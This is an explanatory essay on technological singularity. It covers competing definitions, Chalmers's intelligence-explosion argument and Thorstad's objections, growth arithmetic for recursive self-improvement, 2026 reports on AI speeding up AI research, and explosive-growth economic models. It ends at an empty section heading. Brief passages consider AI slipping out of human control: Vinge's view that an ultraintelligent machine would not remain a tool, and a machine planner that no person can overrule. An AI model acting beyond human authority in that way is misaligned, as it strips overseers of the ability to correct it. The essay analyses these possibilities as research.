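# The plausibility of economic, post-capitalist, humanist and no-singularity futures

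## What a technological singularity is, and what would count as not having one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history that would occur if machine intelligence began to speed up its own improvement. Technological progress has so far been limited by human minds, which change little from one generation to the next. If machines took over the work of inventing better machines, that limit would disappear, and change might be too fast or too deep for existing institutions to survive. Nobody knows whether this can happen. Computer scientists, novelists, economists and philosophers have argued about it for more than sixty years, often using the word to mean different things.

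The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled in 1958 that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to make the term popular. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) noted that von Neumann still appeared to mean ordinary progress, not minds greater than human. The term remained ambiguous, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counted nine meanings in the literature. One of them, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of the others.

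Many accounts also assume that private investors fund the machines for profit and that private owners still hold them afterwards. Neither assumption follows simply from machines improving machines. Other writers have described economies that no longer run on private capital (post-capitalist futures), societies in which very advanced technology continues to serve human flourishing (humanist futures), and futures in which no singularity occurs. The plausibility of each depends first on what "singularity" means.

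### Four meanings of the word

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Critics object that each round may yield less improvement than the last. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations omit that condition.

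The loop can include parts of the economy beyond software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, which needs only AI systems improving AI software, from an AI-technology explosion, which also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion, which needs better chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round means training a new model, and the production loop has the longest because each round means building factories.

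Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. He argued that once something smarter than people drives events, people must discard their existing models of the future. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) compared people trying to understand the world after that point to a flatworm trying to understand opera. Vinge named four routes to a singularity: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. His singularity therefore requires greater-than-human intelligence, but not necessarily AI. Without such intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

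In *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his models the rate of progress doubles every decade, so he estimated that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He treats human-level AI as a precursor to the singularity, which the questions and answers accompanying the book place later, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancement cannot follow. Kurzweil's account thus includes Good's loop and some of Vinge's horizon, though he doubts that the horizon is opaque. He thinks people can reason about the singularity, just as physicists draw conclusions about black holes without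 having been inside one.

In economics, a singularity is a sustained rise in the growth rate of output far beyond historical experience. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years; at 30 percent it would double in under three. The models behind this definition predate present-day AI, and some don't include machines. Sandberg describes one that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas support more people, and both become infinite at a definite date. Sandberg briefly extends this reasoning to AI, arguing that if mental capital could be copied, as a program or an emulated brain could be, extremely rapid growth would become likely.

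### Exponential growth, and growth that reaches infinity

A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage in every period, so it always takes the same time to double. It can become enormous, but it is finite at every date. In growth towards a finite-time singularity, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the whole infinite series takes twenty years.

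Kurzweil's acceleration lies between the two. A quantity whose growth rate doubles every decade eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but, as Kurzweil points out, it is still finite at every date. The table shows how many years each kind of growth needs if its first doubling takes ten years.

| Doublings completed | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles every decade | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
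|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 34.6 | 19.98 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 20 |

The first and last columns of years differ in how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. In the simplest equation that Sandberg reviews, knowledge grows exponentially if new knowledge arrives in proportion to the existing stock, and reaches infinity at a finite date if it arrives more than in proportion.

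Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity would become infinite, and some growth theorists therefore reject every equation that leads to infinity. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because a model can describe an economy well for a long time and fail only near the end, when some factor outside the model takes over. The infinity is then a sign that the regime is about to change. The absurdity of infinite output therefore rules out few claims about a singularity. The arguments of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil don't depend on infinite output, and an economist can predict 30 percent growth without it.

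### Three schools, and the people who expected none

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted believers in a singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

- **Accelerating Change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
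- **Event Horizon** is Vinge's. At its core is the thought that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind. In the strong form nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could say where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at its level.
- **Intelligence Explosion** is Good's school and Yudkowsky's own. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the climb.

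The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That forecast contradicts the strong form of Event Horizon, because it tries to predict what a smarter mind will do. It also contradicts the strong form of Intelligence Explosion, because progress at machine speed would be much faster than Moore's law predicts.

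People who later discussed this scheme asked which school had turned out right, and added a fourth for those who expected steady or slowing growth and no singularity. The answer is not yet clear. Rapid progress in AI since 2007 is evidence against the view that the field would stall, and it fits the core of Accelerating Change. It is much weaker evidence for or against the strong forms of the other two schools, which concern what happens after machines surpass people in every area. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way, but he described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is at most a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, and someone could accept all of it and still reject a singularity in Good's sense.

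### Superhuman AI in an economy growing at 3 percent

It is logically possible for AI systems to design their own successors and far surpass every human mind within a few years while world output keeps growing at 3 percent a year. Power stations take years to build, and a trial of a slow-acting drug has to wait for the drug to act. Takahashi (2023) points out in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that every physical phenomenon has its own time constant. A machine that needs new hardware or experimental results must wait for them, however fast it computes. Governments might also restrict what AI systems are allowed to do. A task or input that stays slow or scarce is a bottleneck that limits the gain from improving everything else.

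Good's singularity has occurred in this world. Vinge's has too, in most respects, although a forecast of 3 percent growth would have stayed correct throughout. Whether Kurzweil's has occurred depends on whether human life has changed irreversibly, which we can't determine from growth statistics. The economists' singularity has clearly not occurred. Conversely, billions of copies of a machine no smarter than a competent engineer might double output every three years without any intelligence explosion.

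This makes a single definition difficult. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But his examples of what accelerates include intelligence, computing power per dollar and economic growth, and in the 3 percent case these do not all accelerate together. He also reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson thinks the next step need be no more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier rises in complexity.

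"No singularity" is ambiguous in the same way. It covers any future in which the break does not occur, whether because it is impossible, something blocks it, change comes gradually, or people refuse it or cut it short. In the blocked version, which Vinge described in 1993, designers fail to automate their own increasingly complex work, hardware improvement levels off, and the world has very powerful computers that never "wake up". Vinge later added other signs, including spectacular failures in large automation projects, followed by falling demand for better chips that no one can use properly. In Takahashi's "upper-bound" scenario, machines have an inherent ceiling below human level and never act without human instructions. Either outcome would rule out the singularities that Good and Vinge described, at least through AI. The 3 percent case rules out only the economic singularity, so calling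 it a future without a singularity would mislead readers who had Good's definition in mind.

### Who owns the machines, and who decides

"Capital" can mean an input or a social relation. As an input, it is the machines, buildings, chips and power stations used in production, whoever owns them. As a social relation, it is the private ownership of those things for profit, with the profit reinvested to earn more. A full-stack explosion in Forethought's sense needs a great deal of capital as an input, because it depends on chip factories, but it needs capital as a social relation only if nobody but profit-seeking owners could or would build those factories.

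The named futures therefore answer three separate questions:

- Does the break happen, and in which of the four meanings?
- Who owns the means of production?
- Do people keep authority over the technology?

"Post-capitalist" is about ownership, and means that private ownership, wage labour and profit no longer mainly organise production. "Humanist" is about authority, and means that people keep control of very advanced technology, whose purpose is their flourishing. A future can be both, for example if the public owns automated factories and elected bodies decide what they make. It can also be post-capitalist without being humanist, if a machine planner allocates everything and no person can overrule it. Under private ownership, most people might have a real say over the machines or none. Several of these arrangements could exist without a singularity.

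Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all expected a break, but they disagreed about who would be in control after it. Good left the question open by adding the condition that the machine be docile. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology, which would leave no separate party to control it. In his definition of the singularity, he touches on ownership only by including business models among the things that will be transformed, and he doesn't specify how they will change.

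A future is possible if it breaks no law of logic or nature, and plausible if it also fits present knowledge and someone can describe a mechanism that would lead to it. It is probable only if the evidence makes it more likely than not. Vinge distinguished plausible from probable in his 2007 talk. He explored three futures without a singularity but still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

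## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in a few sentences, which gave critics little to analyze. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restates it as an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, whether or not anything becomes infinite. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind the argument. Part of the dispute has since moved from philosophy to measurement, because AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research is done by AI systems.

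### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

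It follows that there will be AI++. Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument's conclusion is weaker than what many of its supporters claim.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will to build the next system, or an active effort to prevent it, and Chalmers thought these were the most likely. The definition deliberately excludes a lack of capacity, so it would not count as a defeater if human designers simply couldn't build anything smarter than themselves. Proponents of the argument must answer that kind of objection directly.

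Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, that people will probably learn to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave as a human does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought exceeds anything a computer can do, and Chalmers replies that the premise doesn't require an ordinary computer. John Searle argued that a machine could behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

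The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI by a method they can improve. Parents produce human-level intelligence but have no obvious way to adapt reproduction to produce more. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter brain. With machine learning, by contrast, designers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. An opponent of the premise has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop at such a limit.

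The third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, even an endless series of machines never gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Both cases begin with the same first step, so no one could tell from that step alone which was under way.

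Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and some correlation between that ability and the ones people care about. Without the correlation, programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems hardly changes.

### Thorstad's objections

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, so he does not contest the first premise. He also allows that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge, and the second premise requires little more than that. His objections are to the third premise, which requires growth to continue across many rounds.

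Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because its productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, because the problems themselves become harder, no matter who works on them.

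The second difficulty is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad sees likely examples in mining, factory building and power generation. Chips also face physical limits. The transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove.

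Chalmers conceded in 2010 that most feedback loops in nature slow down as resources run out. He and Thorstad disagree about how much growth is possible before that happens. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to any physical limit, and he thought foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of AI+. Even under a tenfold ceiling, research at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. Physical limits guarantee that growth stops eventually, but they don't show that it stops before AI++, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they make a singularity impossible.

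Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because players' strength is measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Chalmers had warned that a measure on which intelligence explodes can always be rescaled into one on which it doesn't. The weather prediction example is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

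Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's own evidence is stronger. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis against diminishing returns mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a small difference in design ability had made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and can't show that the thesis holds through many later rounds of improvement. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Chalmers has a partial defence, since the thesis only has to hold for one type of system and for enough generations to reach AI++. But he gave no evidence that it holds for that long.

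The other target is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom modelled the rate at which machine intelligence improves as the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If effort grows in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. He supported this case with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had produced regular doublings. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

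Some of this criticism does not apply to Chalmers's version of the argument, because Thorstad criticizes a version that requires faster growth. Thorstad argues that even a doubling every two years would often be too slow for an intelligence explosion, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Chalmers's version requires only that AI++ follow within decades of AI+. A reader could therefore accept all of Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth and still expect superintelligence within a working lifetime of the first AI+.

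### The threshold r

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that ideas become harder to find. An intelligence explosion depends on whether they become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them. The measure of this is r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software would make the software four times as capable.

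Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that software twice as capable does research twice as fast, and that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. At r = 2, the second doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the first because ideas have become harder to find. The AI systems now work twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long, or 8.5 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so the second takes 14.3 months even at twice the speed. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings get faster only when r is above one.

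| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17 | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase. At r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 41 months, however many there are, so the equation has a finite-time singularity. Real software would stop following the equation before then, because r would fall as the possible improvements ran out. At r = 0.8, the loop still produces large gains, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

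Semiconductors show how this changes Thorstad's first objection. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. If cumulative effort grew in step with yearly effort, r for chips was about 5, far above one even though research productivity collapsed. The same arithmetic weakens Thorstad's correction of Bostrom. A doubling took eighteen times as much effort by the end, but Bostrom's equation counts effort per unit, and late doublings added so many more transistors than early ones that recalcitrance measured in transistors fell. Thorstad's better point is that transistors are not intelligence, so an r of 5 for chips may correspond to a much lower r for what the chips can do.

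The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Their baseline model adds two effects. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which speeds up the search. With staff and computing power fixed, progress accelerates if the total exceeds one, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration, and slows if the total is below one. In the example with fixed chips, the first effect is 1 − 1/r and the second is 1, so the total exceeds one exactly when r does.

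Cunningham and colleagues report that the first effect is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and by Eth and Davidson in 2025, likewise suggest that progress wouldn't sustain itself without further feedback. But the first effect equals 1 − 1/r, which is below one for every positive value of r, whether r is 0.8 or 5. Finding it below one therefore confirms that research doesn't accelerate by itself, but doesn't show what happens when AI systems do the research.

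Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough calibration for that case. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of their own speedup, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 15 percent gain per point multiplies productivity by four, while a 9 percent gain multiplies it by 2.4. They therefore conclude that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though the gain per point has been rising.

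In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the researchers behind the estimate described its calibration as very loose and a first draft. They were least certain how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. Outsiders also lack basic data, such as how fast algorithms improve inside the companies and what share of the technical advances AI systems produce. The note lists possible bottlenecks in data, experiments and the computing power for training and running models. The researchers did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

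### Evidence from 2026 that the loop has begun

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". Asianet Newsable reported that he said the year had brought convincing evidence that it had begun, and that he pointed to AI systems that solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology and contribute to research. He described a feedback loop in which better AI would lead to discoveries, the discoveries would improve technology and infrastructure, and these would support still better AI. Most of the acceleration he expects is still to come. His claim is easy to defend if any feedback counts as a singularity, but much harder if the feedback has to sustain itself, as Good's argument requires.

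There is plenty of evidence that AI progress feeds back into AI development to some degree. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. But code is only an input to research, and a company can write eight times as much of it without making eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still treats AI that fully builds its own successor as a future development.

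OpenAI's figures measure research more directly. In a report of 18 November, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents complete research and development tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, which would raise the rates even if the models had not improved. Results also varied by type of task, with agents handling 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for running finished models.

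The same report gives some evidence on whether research ideas come from people or AI agents. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that the agents lack research taste, and one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

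*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) sets out to model a pattern that several prominent researchers had observed, in which AI agents contribute to frontier research but make only the easy improvements. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further one percent took humans very roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions. If agents make the easy improvements first, early measurements will overstate how much they can add later, as in Thorstad's fishing problem.

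The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access to the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. Human researchers were still in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

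Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR put AI's share of the acceleration at 80 percent with "substantial uncertainty", and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market launch. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but found it hard to say by how much. His reason may be sound, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

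Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves little weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. Even if the estimate were right for individuals, the models' scores rose only about twice as fast. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the newest model had been in use for only part of the year. The rest could come from overestimation, or from steps that AI assistants cannot shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

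The benchmark trend is better evidence, and it surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi adds that the public models alone could still suggest a single jump followed by the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading hard to maintain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

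Yet progress can double in speed while the loop stays below the threshold. In models like that of Cunningham and colleagues, weak feedback multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs. If the total elasticity rises from 0 to 0.5, long-run growth doubles, but it would still fade if staff and computing power stopped growing. Both are still growing, and according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The 1.9-fold speedup could therefore come from a strong loop in its early stages or from a weaker loop while investment keeps rising. If capability growth kept accelerating after the growth of computing power had slowed, that would point to the strong loop.

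Small experiments examine recursion more directly by testing whether an improved system is also better at making the next improvement. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) describes a system called AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. The gains carried over to tasks it had not seen, but nobody showed that the later versions were better at making improvements. The article also describes an OpenAI index of models' ability to take part in AI research, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent. OpenAI has not published the full tasks or their weights, and the index doesn't measure recursive gains.

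In a preprint from November, a model went further in one respect by editing its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a best gain of 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but it found nothing establishing that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

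Clark also expects science as a whole to speed up, which requires more than a loop inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues warn that systems might improve rapidly at optimising AI research without improving as much at broader, economically valuable work. Chalmers listed this lack of correlation among the obstacles to an intelligence explosion in 2010. Almost all the company measurements of 2026 concern coding, training runs and benchmarks, where a computer can check the result quickly. They provide little evidence about research whose results must come from a laboratory or a clinical trial.

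## Economic singularity: when growth could become explosive

An intelligence explosion would make machines far more capable, but an economic singularity requires economic output to grow much faster. A common threshold for "explosive" growth is 30 percent a year, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used in a report on world output. Estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress.

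### Why labour limits growth

A simple growth model has three ingredients. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Labour, L, is the number of workers, and A stands for ideas, meaning everything people know about how to produce things. Together they give output, Y:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponents match the shares of US income that go to capital and labour, about 40 and 60 percent. Because they add up to one, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32 percent, because the same number of workers has twice as many machines to run.

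Investment alone can't keep an economy growing. Suppose an economy has capital worth 3.5 years of output, saves 24 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Savings add about 7 percent to the capital stock and wear removes 5 percent, so capital grows by about 2 percent a year. If people saved more, capital would grow faster than output for a while. But each extra machine would add less output than the one before and wear out just as quickly, so growth would gradually return to its old rate.

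In the long run, only more workers or better ideas can sustain growth. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine. But people have to find ideas first, and good ones become harder to find. Labour therefore limits growth in research as well as in production. The growth economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, through both electrification and computing.

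Growth accelerated in earlier centuries, and Open Philanthropy explains this with the same loop between people and ideas as in Kremer's model. The loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer.

### When machines replace workers

Machines that could do everything workers do would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more of them. Under full automation, capital takes labour's place in the equation, and output becomes

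Y = B × K

where B is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output, so extra capital no longer brings diminishing returns. If the economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share d of its capital to wear, it grows at the rate

g = s × B − d

every year, even without new workers or new ideas.

This growth need not be fast. If capital were still worth 3.5 years of output, saving 24 percent of output would produce the same 2 percent growth as before. Growth speeds up only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce. If capital were worth just one year of output, the same savings rate would produce 19 percent growth, and saving half of output would produce 45 percent. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how long a complete set of machines, including the power stations and the factories that make robots, takes to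 produce output equal to its own value.

New ideas would then raise B and therefore the growth rate. If B rose by a fixed percentage every year, growth would keep accelerating but would stay finite at every date. If machines also did the research, a larger economy could put more machines into research, B would rise faster, and growth would accelerate further. In this second loop, growth can become infinite in a finite time. The loop doesn't need to pass a threshold, such as r = 1 in the software loop, because the number of machines doing research rises every year, whereas the software loop had a fixed stock of chips. Provided that machines do everything, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

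In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) use models of this type to examine talk of singularities. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which began with looms and steam engines and may extend to the work of paralegals, pathologists and perhaps researchers. They consider both AI that helps make goods and AI that helps make ideas.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why growth might rise about tenfold. A workforce of AI systems that grows with output would bring back increasing returns, because more output would again fund more research. That workforce could also expand much faster than a human population. Automating many tasks within a few years would also cause a large one-time jump in output, which could look like explosive growth while it lasted, even in an economy with no singularity.

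### Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date

Suppose that output grows at a rate g today and that the growth rate rises with output to the power e. If today's output counts as one unit, the growth rate at any later time is g × Y^e. When e is zero, growth is exponential. When e is positive, every increase in output speeds up the next one:

dY/dt = g × Y^(1 + e)

Dividing both sides by Y^(1 + e) and integrating from today gives

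Y^(−e) = 1 − e × g × t

The left side falls to zero only if output becomes infinite, and the right side falls to zero when t = 1/(e × g). With growth of 2 percent and e = 0.5, that happens after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

| Years from now | Output (today = 1) | Growth rate at that moment | Output if growth stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 2.7 |
| 80 | 25 | 10% | 5 |
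| 90 | 100 | 20% | 6 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% | 7.2 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 |

The economy would look mostly ordinary for half a century, and most of the growth would come in the last decade. The date is also sensitive to e, which nobody can measure precisely. It moves to 125 years from now if e = 0.4, and to 83 years from now if e = 0.6.

The last row is physically impossible. Production needs energy and matter, and people can reach only a finite amount of either in a given time because nothing travels faster than light. The example breaks down well before year 100. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, so if energy use grew in step with output, the economy of year 99 would need more energy than that sunlight supplies. More efficient production would postpone the problem, but all production needs some energy.

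These models may still describe growth in the years before those limits take effect. Sandberg defended them by arguing that an equation that fails in year 99 may still be right in year 80. In the models, the growth rate is proportional to Y^e, where Y is output, so Y^e must increase fifteenfold for growth to rise from 2 to 30 percent. That takes a fifteenfold increase in output if e is 1, but a 225-fold increase if e is 0.5, and physical limits might stop the acceleration before then.

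The example also doesn't support forecasts of explosive growth within a decade or two, because its growth rate takes 80 years to reach 10 percent. Such forecasts require AI to raise the growth rate directly by replacing workers soon and cheaply.

### Bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

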